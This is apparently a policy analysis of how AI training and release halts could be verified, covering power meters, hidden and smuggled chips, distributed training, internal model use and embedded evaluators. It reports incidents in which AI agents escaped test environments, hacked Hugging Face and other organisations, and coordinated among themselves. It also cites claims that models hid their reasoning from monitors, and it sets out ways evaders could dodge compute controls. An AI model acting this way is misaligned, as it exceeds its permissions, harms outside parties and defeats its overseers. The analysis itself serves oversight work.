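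Inspectors who care only about training can narrow the range more easily by assuming that hidden work uses a 16-bit format. Frontier developers would probably have to train in one, since 8-bit integers aren't practical for pretraining a frontier model. This assumption lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66, and re-running the declared work at a known clock speed would lower it further to 0.23.

Even a β of 0.059 would leave room for a large training run. At the example site, that allows about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP a month at peak speed, which is more than the old American reporting threshold of 10^26 and 150 times MIRI's limit of 10^24. To rule out a run at MIRI's limit within a month, β would have to be about 0.0004.

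This is consistent with the better results from the site-level test, because β uses only the total energy and ignores the rhythm that reveals training. A site meter could show a clear training rhythm, and the verifier still couldn't tell whether the run used a tenth of the limit or ten times the limit.

Power meters would be most useful under a complete ban on training, because any confirmed training rhythm would be a violation, whatever the size of the run. MIRI's draft allows smaller runs, so a site could show that rhythm lawfully. Inspectors would then have to work out which run produced it and how much computing that run had used. The energy reading is too imprecise to determine this, so they would have to go back to the operator's records and re-run a sample of the jobs.

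## Finding computing that was never declared

A power meter covers only the building it is wired to, and an operator's records may list only the chips it has declared. If a government trains a forbidden model in a warehouse inspectors don't know about, its declared sites can pass every test without any cheating. Verifying a training halt therefore depends on finding hidden chips as well as monitoring known ones.

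### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

In July 2026 Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, published *How to Catch a GPU*, which divides enforcing a compute limit into three tasks. Inspectors have to keep operators from misusing chips in monitored facilities, make sure every new chip goes to such a facility, and find existing chips that nobody declared.

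Koopmanschap and Barten then asked what happens to each task as a dangerous training run needs fewer chips. They expect inspectors to keep control of known chips, because inspectors can watch each one and, as a last resort, have the operator cut the power. They also expect governments to keep track of new chips, because so few factories make them. Somebody might eventually build a secret chip factory, but it would be bigger and easier to spot than the small data centre it supplied.

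Inspectors don't know where to look for hidden chips. Smaller sites are harder to find because they employ fewer people, use less electricity and look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more ordinary buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first. But if inspectors track every new chip, they only need to find the hidden stock once, when the agreement begins.

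Their ranking holds only if the known chips can be switched off. When chips stay on to serve customers, a lower limit makes monitoring harder too, because a smaller run uses less of a site's chip-hours. But inspectors can install better meters or ask for more records at a known site, which they can't do at one they haven't found.

### How much computing is unaccounted for

When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They describe these as chips, but the total seems to be in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

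Chinese customers owned 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million, and smaller companies and unknown buyers owned the rest. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership mentions dozens of small cloud companies, government-backed projects and scientific laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave on the order of a million with no known owner. About 1,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, so a thousandth of those untraced chips would be enough.

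Epoch AI has located many more sites since then. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Governments should do much better than Epoch AI, which relies on public documents and commercial satellite images, because they can demand sales records and search buildings. But Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites first, and it warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

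Sales records also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That would be about a third of the country's AI computing.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to allow for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each one probably sold. The first method depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about 25% of smuggling, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

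In one of the largest alleged cases, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI cautions that most of the allegations it collected remain unproven in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, since selling them is legal in China. If China joined a treaty, it could probably find and declare most of them. American inspectors would have trouble checking that declaration, because they would have no reliable sales record to compare it with.

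### Cooling equipment, heat and grid power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Large data centres therefore have cooling units with big fans on the roof or around the walls. Epoch AI looks for these in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

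The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of the amount of computing inside:

power used by the computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI's cooling model includes an overhead for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. It can make similar estimates for sites it has no permission to enter. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the cooling model and company disclosures to put a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

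These signs fade at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may fail below that:

| Size of site | Cooling equipment | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings this small, which need only about 2,000 square metres |
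| 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 MW) | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes mainly from a single classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. Some large sites might also escape a search for cooling equipment. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as newer chips use more power in the same space.

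Investigators could also search electricity records for data centres, whose demand stays high around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Investigators could check these one by one, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similarly steady demand. A site using 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers. Unlike a satellite search, which needs no one's cooperation, this method also requires the local utility's help, and a government hiding a site could tell the utility to refuse.

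A government could hide even a large site, for example by putting the chips in a factory that already has cooling towers and a big power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

MIRI's limit is low enough that someone could break it without anything so big. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights on eleven racks of Nvidia chips. The run would take about three months and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The model needs relatively little computing for its size because it uses only 23 billion of its weights for each token.

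Those racks hold 792 chips, equivalent to roughly 2,000 H100s. At one megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents, the site would need about 2 megawatts, a fifth of the smallest load that satellites reliably detect. Marin publishes its work as it goes, and Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) said pretraining would finish on 1 December. But someone could secretly do a run of the same size, nearly three times MIRI's limit, and satellites would probably miss it.

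### Training spread over many sites

An operator could also split a training run across many sites so that none had more than a few machines. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres.

Training across distant machines is slow because they normally have to combine their gradients after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a 671-billion-weight model over the internet. Researchers have since found ways to send much less data.

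One is to let each participant train its own copy of the model for a while before comparing notes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion weights that strangers trained together over ordinary internet connections. There were about 20 of them at a time, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). Each participant trained for 30 steps, then worked out how far its weights had moved and shared only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes. It sent each of those as 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position, where a full record would use 32 bits for every change:

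compression = (4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146

The software saved the changes it left out and added them to the next round. For 72 billion weights, this compression cuts each participant's message from 288 gigabytes to about 2. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, which Epoch AI treats as typical, sending the message would take under five minutes instead of nearly 11 hours.

The resulting model was broadly comparable to Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. It was therefore well behind the frontier, but it seems to be the largest model that anyone has fully pretrained over the internet.

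This method requires every participant to have enough memory for the whole model. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an alternative that divides the model's layers between machines, each of which passes its results to the next. Cruz's team used 48 separate A100 chips in five American data centres to train a model with 100 billion weights, at about 65% of the speed chips in one building would have reached. They stopped after two days because of the cost. At the same pace, those chips would have needed about eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

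*Agora* (2026) reports a smaller but complete run, called Pluralis-8B, in which 330 contributors used mostly consumer graphics cards. A register of AI chips would probably not include those cards, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer cards |
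| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 20 participants with eight B200s each |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 single A100s in five data centres |

The largest of these runs used about half of MIRI's limit and less than a hundredth of the old American reporting threshold of 10^26. A government could probably manage a larger run by connecting its hidden sites with private fibre-optic cables and using the same chips at all of them. The public projects are also easy to find because they have to recruit volunteers, and an inspector could join, whereas a government using its own staff would not need to advertise for volunteers.

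### MIRI's memory limit

MIRI's draft treaty requires owners to register any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, have links between machines that together exceed 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. The last condition covers distributed training, but it is hard to enforce. An inspector who found one small group of chips would have to prove that it was part of a larger cluster, which the owner could deny.

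The 25-gigabit figure was a compromise. It is faster than almost any home or office connection, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident, and it is slower than the links that usually join AI chips. But the machines in the Orion run typically uploaded at less than 0.9 gigabits a second.

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that a cluster must also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the same as 16 H100s.

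The change matters most for older or slower chips, which can have a lot of memory for their speed. An A100 can have the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 but is only about a third as fast. Under the original definition, an evader could have put 50 A100s, with 4,000 gigabytes in total, in one unregistered group. The new limit allows 16, with 1,280 gigabytes, which also restricts the size of model that each group can train by itself. At a common allowance of 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimiser's records, the largest model that fits falls from 250 billion weights to 80 billion.

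MIRI estimates that under the new limit, secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips costs nearly twice as much and requires five times as many groups. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

MIRI would rely on other measures besides the definition to catch evaders. Governments would already have gathered most existing chips into monitored sites, leaving few to hide. A secret frontier run would need tens of thousands of groups of chips, and technicians would have to visit each one. The treaty would reward and protect people who reported such work, and MIRI thinks an evader could never be sure that everyone would stay quiet. The United States and China could also inspect sites at random or on suspicion. Evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the rest, although the evader could disguise the connections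 with VPNs and misleading traffic.

This argument is fairly convincing for a frontier-scale run, but a run that barely exceeds the treaty's limit needs far fewer people. At 40% utilisation, 63 groups of 16 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, and ten would do it in six months. Slow connections would raise those numbers somewhat, but a small, loyal team could still look after a few dozen rooms of equipment. As training becomes more efficient, each room can produce a more capable model.

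### Secret services under a release halt

A company can't secretly sell a banned model to the public, because customers have to be able to find it. Inspectors can find it the same way, without locating the chips it runs on.

Secret use by a few trusted people doesn't have this weakness, and it takes very little equipment. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, so it would fit on 16 H100s with room to spare. MIRI's draft would let anyone own that many without registering them. At one kilowatt per chip, they would use about 16 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images or a utility's records. A search for hidden computing would therefore be even less likely to find a private service than a secret training run.

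The developer could give an outside client an employee's account on a declared system, so it might not need to hide any chips.

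## What goes on inside a company while release is halted

A company could obey a release halt completely and still run its strongest models for its own staff. By the second half of 2026, such models were doing a large share of the work of building their successors, and an unreleased model had attacked another company.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It also covers how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing.

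Anthropic's own models rated the work on an Epoch AI scale that distinguishes work that AI leads from work in which it only collaborates with people. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the research and did none of it fully autonomously. People therefore still had a part in the 26% that Claude led.

Models that rate their own contribution might exaggerate it, and an outsider would need Anthropic's records to check. But if the method stayed the same, modest errors couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The figure covers Claude in general, so it doesn't show how much of the work came from unreleased versions.

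In August, about 30,000 agents at a time did research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. Anthropic screens each action before an agent carries it out. It screened more than a billion that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000.

Claude is best at work with a clear goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

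Claude is weaker at deciding what to work on, though it is improving. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a wrong direction, and asked Claude models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. Picking only moments when the researcher had gone wrong favours the models in this comparison.

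#### How much faster the research goes

Estimates of AI's overall effect on research vary widely. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

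The poll and the risk report measure different things, since a researcher can produce far more code without the whole company's research speeding up as much. Staff may also be poor judges of their own speed. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

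METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR based this estimate on interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, and it applies to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

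Readers can't fully check this estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely.

If the central estimate is right and the pace held, a company would make about as much progress during a six-month release halt as it used to make in a year. Across METR's range, it would make as much as it used to make in about eight to 18 months.

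Most of that progress would probably be in making models more capable. In a sample week in July, only about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, though the share was 12% for research that AI carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative, because it classed work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

### Weeks of internal use before release

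Companies rarely announce when their staff first get a new model, but other dates can show the minimum time staff had it before the public did. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview by the time of the March poll. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, calls it the first public model of the Mythos class. Staff therefore had a model of that class at least ten weeks before the public did, or 14 weeks if the poll took place at the start of March. Fable 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview, so this is how long the public waited for comparable abilities, not for the same model.

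OpenAI also used Astra internally before releasing it. Around the beginning of August, Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* mentioned ten mathematical results that OpenAI had obtained with the model, which it planned to release later. OpenAI still called Astra "upcoming" on 26 August. By the time Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra joint first with Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI had been using some version of it for well over three weeks.

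| Model | Evidence of internal use | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff poll in March 2026 | Fable 5, of the same class, on 9 June | At least 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's Astra | Mathematical results by about the start of August | After 26 August | At least 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | Training from May or June, evaluations in July | Never planned | No release |
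| A research version of Claude | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November | Still unreleased on 24 November | Unknown |

The gaps are minimums from a period when both companies were free to release. A halt would lengthen them by however long it lasted.

Internal use can also reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways after a limited number of staff began using it. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and closer monitoring, and then let some staff use the model again. A release halt wouldn't have required OpenAI to pause internal access or add these safeguards.

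### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Some of its tasks may have had no solution. Without being told to, the agents escaped their isolated environment and searched other companies' systems for answers.

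An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the model Internal Model 1 and reports that agents running the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and got into an application run by a customer of another cloud company, Modal.

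Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. It didn't know whose model was responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. OpenAI made the connection four days later, but some of its staff had seen warning signs long before:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent posting messages for other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access |
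| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and later resumed its evaluations |
| 11 July | Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation |
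| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI added that the main model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published full reports |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert. OpenAI's account adds that the leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant.

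The public learned who was responsible ten days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents misbehaving. The public did not learn the scale until late August. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted about 700 agents attacking over six days, though earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

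OpenAI never offered Internal Model 1 to outsiders, so its use of the model would have complied with any release halt. A regulator testing OpenAI's public products would have found no sign of the model. Outsiders found out when they did because the agents attacked a company with a capable security team. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network. If they had stayed inside it, the public would have depended on OpenAI to notice and disclose the attack.

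Anthropic's experience suggests that such an incident can go unnoticed for months. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found that several Claude models had escaped test environments and broken into three organisations, in one case as early as April. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed that case for nearly three months, if not longer.

The damage in all these cases seems to have been small. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack also shows that a released model can do similar things when its developer tests it. But developers often weaken a model's safeguards for such tests to find out the most it can do, as OpenAI had done here. An internal version may therefore be more dangerous than the one customers get. In September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

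Even a ban on using new models for AI research might not have prevented the attack, because proposed waiting periods generally let companies continue safety testing.

### Staff who would keep future models internal

Some employees would like their companies to voluntarily stop releasing their best models. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

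Mills's sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that researchers struggled to control them even in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check these details, but both companies have publicised mathematical results from unreleased models.

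An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. That reply concerns only public releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and pointed to the company's delay in pretraining a recent model.

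A release halt would change little for a company that had already decided to keep its best model internal. The company could still earn money by selling what the model produces, such as software or scientific results, unless the law also restricted those sales. Mills notes that some people favour a similar arrangement, in which frontier models stay inside the leading companies and outsiders get access through products for particular fields.

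### What a release halt would still prevent

A release halt would make it much harder for outsiders to misuse a model. Criminals who can't open an account would have to steal the model or get help from someone inside the company. That is a substantial benefit when a model can find serious software flaws or might help someone build a weapon.

The halt would also deny the model to people defending against such attacks. In its first weeks with selected partners, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. A halt on all outside access would end that work while the developer kept a model that could find the same flaws. Willison thinks the Hugging Face attack is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security.

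#### Lost revenue

Supporters of a release halt can also argue that it would slow research by cutting off the revenue that pays for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent revenue projected over a full year, rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Willison (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that puts Anthropic's at $65 billion in July.

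If a halt withdrew every model from sale, OpenAI would lose almost $800 million a week at that rate, and Anthropic $1.25 billion. Few companies could keep paying for their chips for long without new money from investors.

A halt that stopped only new releases would cost much less, because customers could keep paying for existing models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen by 35% within the quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6. That is an increase of about $10 billion a year. Even if the launch had caused the whole increase, blocking the launch for six months would have cost OpenAI about $5 billion.

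Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, although the government kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days in between. Revenue might have grown faster without the interruption. But a newspaper reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived, so the company probably earned much of its income without that model.

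#### Chips that no longer serve customers

Stopping sales could also speed up research by freeing the chips that serve customers. The size of this effect depends on how much of a company's computing goes to serving them. Dean and Larsen give an example of how a company might report its computing in November 2026. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any company:

| Use of computing | Share in the example |
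|---|---|
| Serving customers, including answers later used for training | 21% |
| Checking customers' requests for misuse | 4% |
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If a company with this allocation had to stop serving all outsiders, it would no longer need the 25% of its computing that served customers or checked their requests. Moving all of it to capabilities research would give that research 39% more computing. If the halt removed only a third of the demand, the increase would be about 13%. These figures are inferred from an invented example, and 39% more computing would probably speed up research by less than 39%, since research also needs ideas and people to judge the results.

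Halting only new releases would free up few chips at first, because customers would still be using the old models. The company would mainly free up the extra computing power it had set aside for the new model. Its staff would also have more time for research, since they wouldn't be preparing a launch.

Chips that serve customers are well suited to some kinds of research, such as running internal agents or generating attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning. Some of these chips might be unavailable to the developer, for example because a cloud company owns them and uses them to sell the developer's models itself. The developer would also lose customer conversations as a source of training data.

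Whether the lost revenue or the freed chips matter more probably depends on how long the halt lasts. A company would have paid for most of its chips, or signed contracts for them, before the halt began, so for the first few weeks it would have good reason to use them for research. After a year without sales, it might have to give many of them up. A short, complete withdrawal is therefore the release halt most likely to speed up research.

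A government could prevent this by ordering the company to switch off the chips that had served customers. If those chips had their own power supply, inspectors could use a meter to confirm that the chips stayed off.

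## How an outsider could check internal use

A regulator would need more than company announcements and staff leaks to enforce a limit on internal use. Some laws already require companies to report on internal use, and outside evaluators have started working inside Anthropic.

### What companies must report by law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both adopted in 2025, cover internal use. The European Union's AI Act also covers it, as does the Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Kwon and Casper compared these rules as they stood in January 2026.

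The California and New York laws are nearly identical. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, but they place separate duties on large developers that use frontier models internally. Each developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight. It must send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter, and any report of a serious incident must state whether internal use played a part. California requires incident reports within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, but both require them within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

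New York also makes large developers register with its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. California has no register, but it protects some whistleblowers. Companies there must give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must update them every month on any investigation.

The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use", which seems to include internal use. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper don't think a company could claim that exemption for AI that speeds up its commercial model development, but the exemption's limits remain untested.

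### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in these rules: their scope is unclear, their assessments go out of date quickly, and regulators depend on what companies choose to tell them.

The scope problem is clearest in the state laws, which require a company to review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines extensive use, so a company could let 50 researchers use a new model all day and argue that this was still testing.

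Assessments go out of date because a company can keep changing an internal model. It might assess a model in January and fine-tune it daily in February, and by March the assessment would describe a model that no longer exists. Companies also decide for themselves which changes are large enough to disclose. The European Code is better on paper, since it calls for new assessments when a model's abilities or tools change instead of on a fixed schedule, but the company still judges whether a change matters.

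Quarterly reports are also too slow for the halts that companies have tried so far. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining could have begun and ended between two reports. If a company broke a 14-day waiting period at the start of a quarter, the next report might not come for almost three months.

The information gap matters most for verification. The states receive summaries without the underlying test results or logs, and neither law provides for an independent check of those summaries. New York's register lists the companies that develop frontier models but not the models those companies are running. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment covers only systems that leave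 the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the law with an internal system for years before anyone noticed.

A release halt would widen the information gap. Under both state laws, a company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Under the European Code, it must give regulators a detailed report when it places a model on the market. If nobody may release new models, companies would no longer have to produce these reports, just as their unreleased models pull further ahead of their public ones. Arguably, building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the European market, but a regulator would probably have to win that argument to see the detailed report during a halt.

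The reports that Kwon and Casper describe don't account for a company's chips, so a regulator couldn't use them to confirm a training halt. Incident reports wouldn't help either, because a forbidden run can finish without an accident. An employee might reveal the run, but California's whistleblower protection is for staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules computing jobs and notices one that shouldn't be there might not qualify.

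### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An outsider can learn much more by working inside a company than by reading its quarterly summaries. In September 2026 Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

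Later that month, Anthropic announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and speak directly to staff. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation.

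METR's access is better documented. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. SecureBio, another non-profit, is working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Hugging Face is in early discussions about joining.

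METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research gives an idea of what such a team can see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the study lists data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing used for training in each area, internal models' test scores, and forecasts for a future model.

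That's most of what an evaluator would need to notice that a large forbidden run had started. Pretraining would suddenly take up far more computing, and a new model would appear in the forecasts. But METR was studying the pace of research and had no reason to search for hidden jobs. To confirm a training halt, evaluators would also have to check the training figures against a count of every chip the company owns or rents. Otherwise a run on rented chips might never appear in them.

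#### What the evaluators may publish

METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories they set beforehand, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may tell readers that information was removed and whether an important finding depends on it.

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

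In November a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's study of research speed. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf to supply the full version or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

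Secrecy might be less of a problem for a halt, because the finding can be very short. Competitors would learn almost nothing from "No pretraining run above the limit began before 15 January." The evidence behind it would be harder to publish, since Anthropic gives computing and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to share. A government would get an answer from people it had reason to trust, but it couldn't check their work without sending its own inspectors.

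#### Who pays, and who else has evaluators

An evaluator paid by the company whose halt it confirms has a reason to avoid awkward questions. Anthropic believes evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. METR took no payment for its study, only free use of Anthropic's models. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

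Embedded evaluators also have no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence. In November Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a future law. Until there is such a law, Anthropic can presumably end the evaluators' access whenever it likes, and a company about to break a halt would have good reason to do so.

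Other companies have given outsiders more limited access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to cover a whole company and to repeat periodically, whether or not anyone releases a model. Repeated reviews would catch a short breach only if it left traces, but unlike transparency reports, they would continue during a halt on releases.

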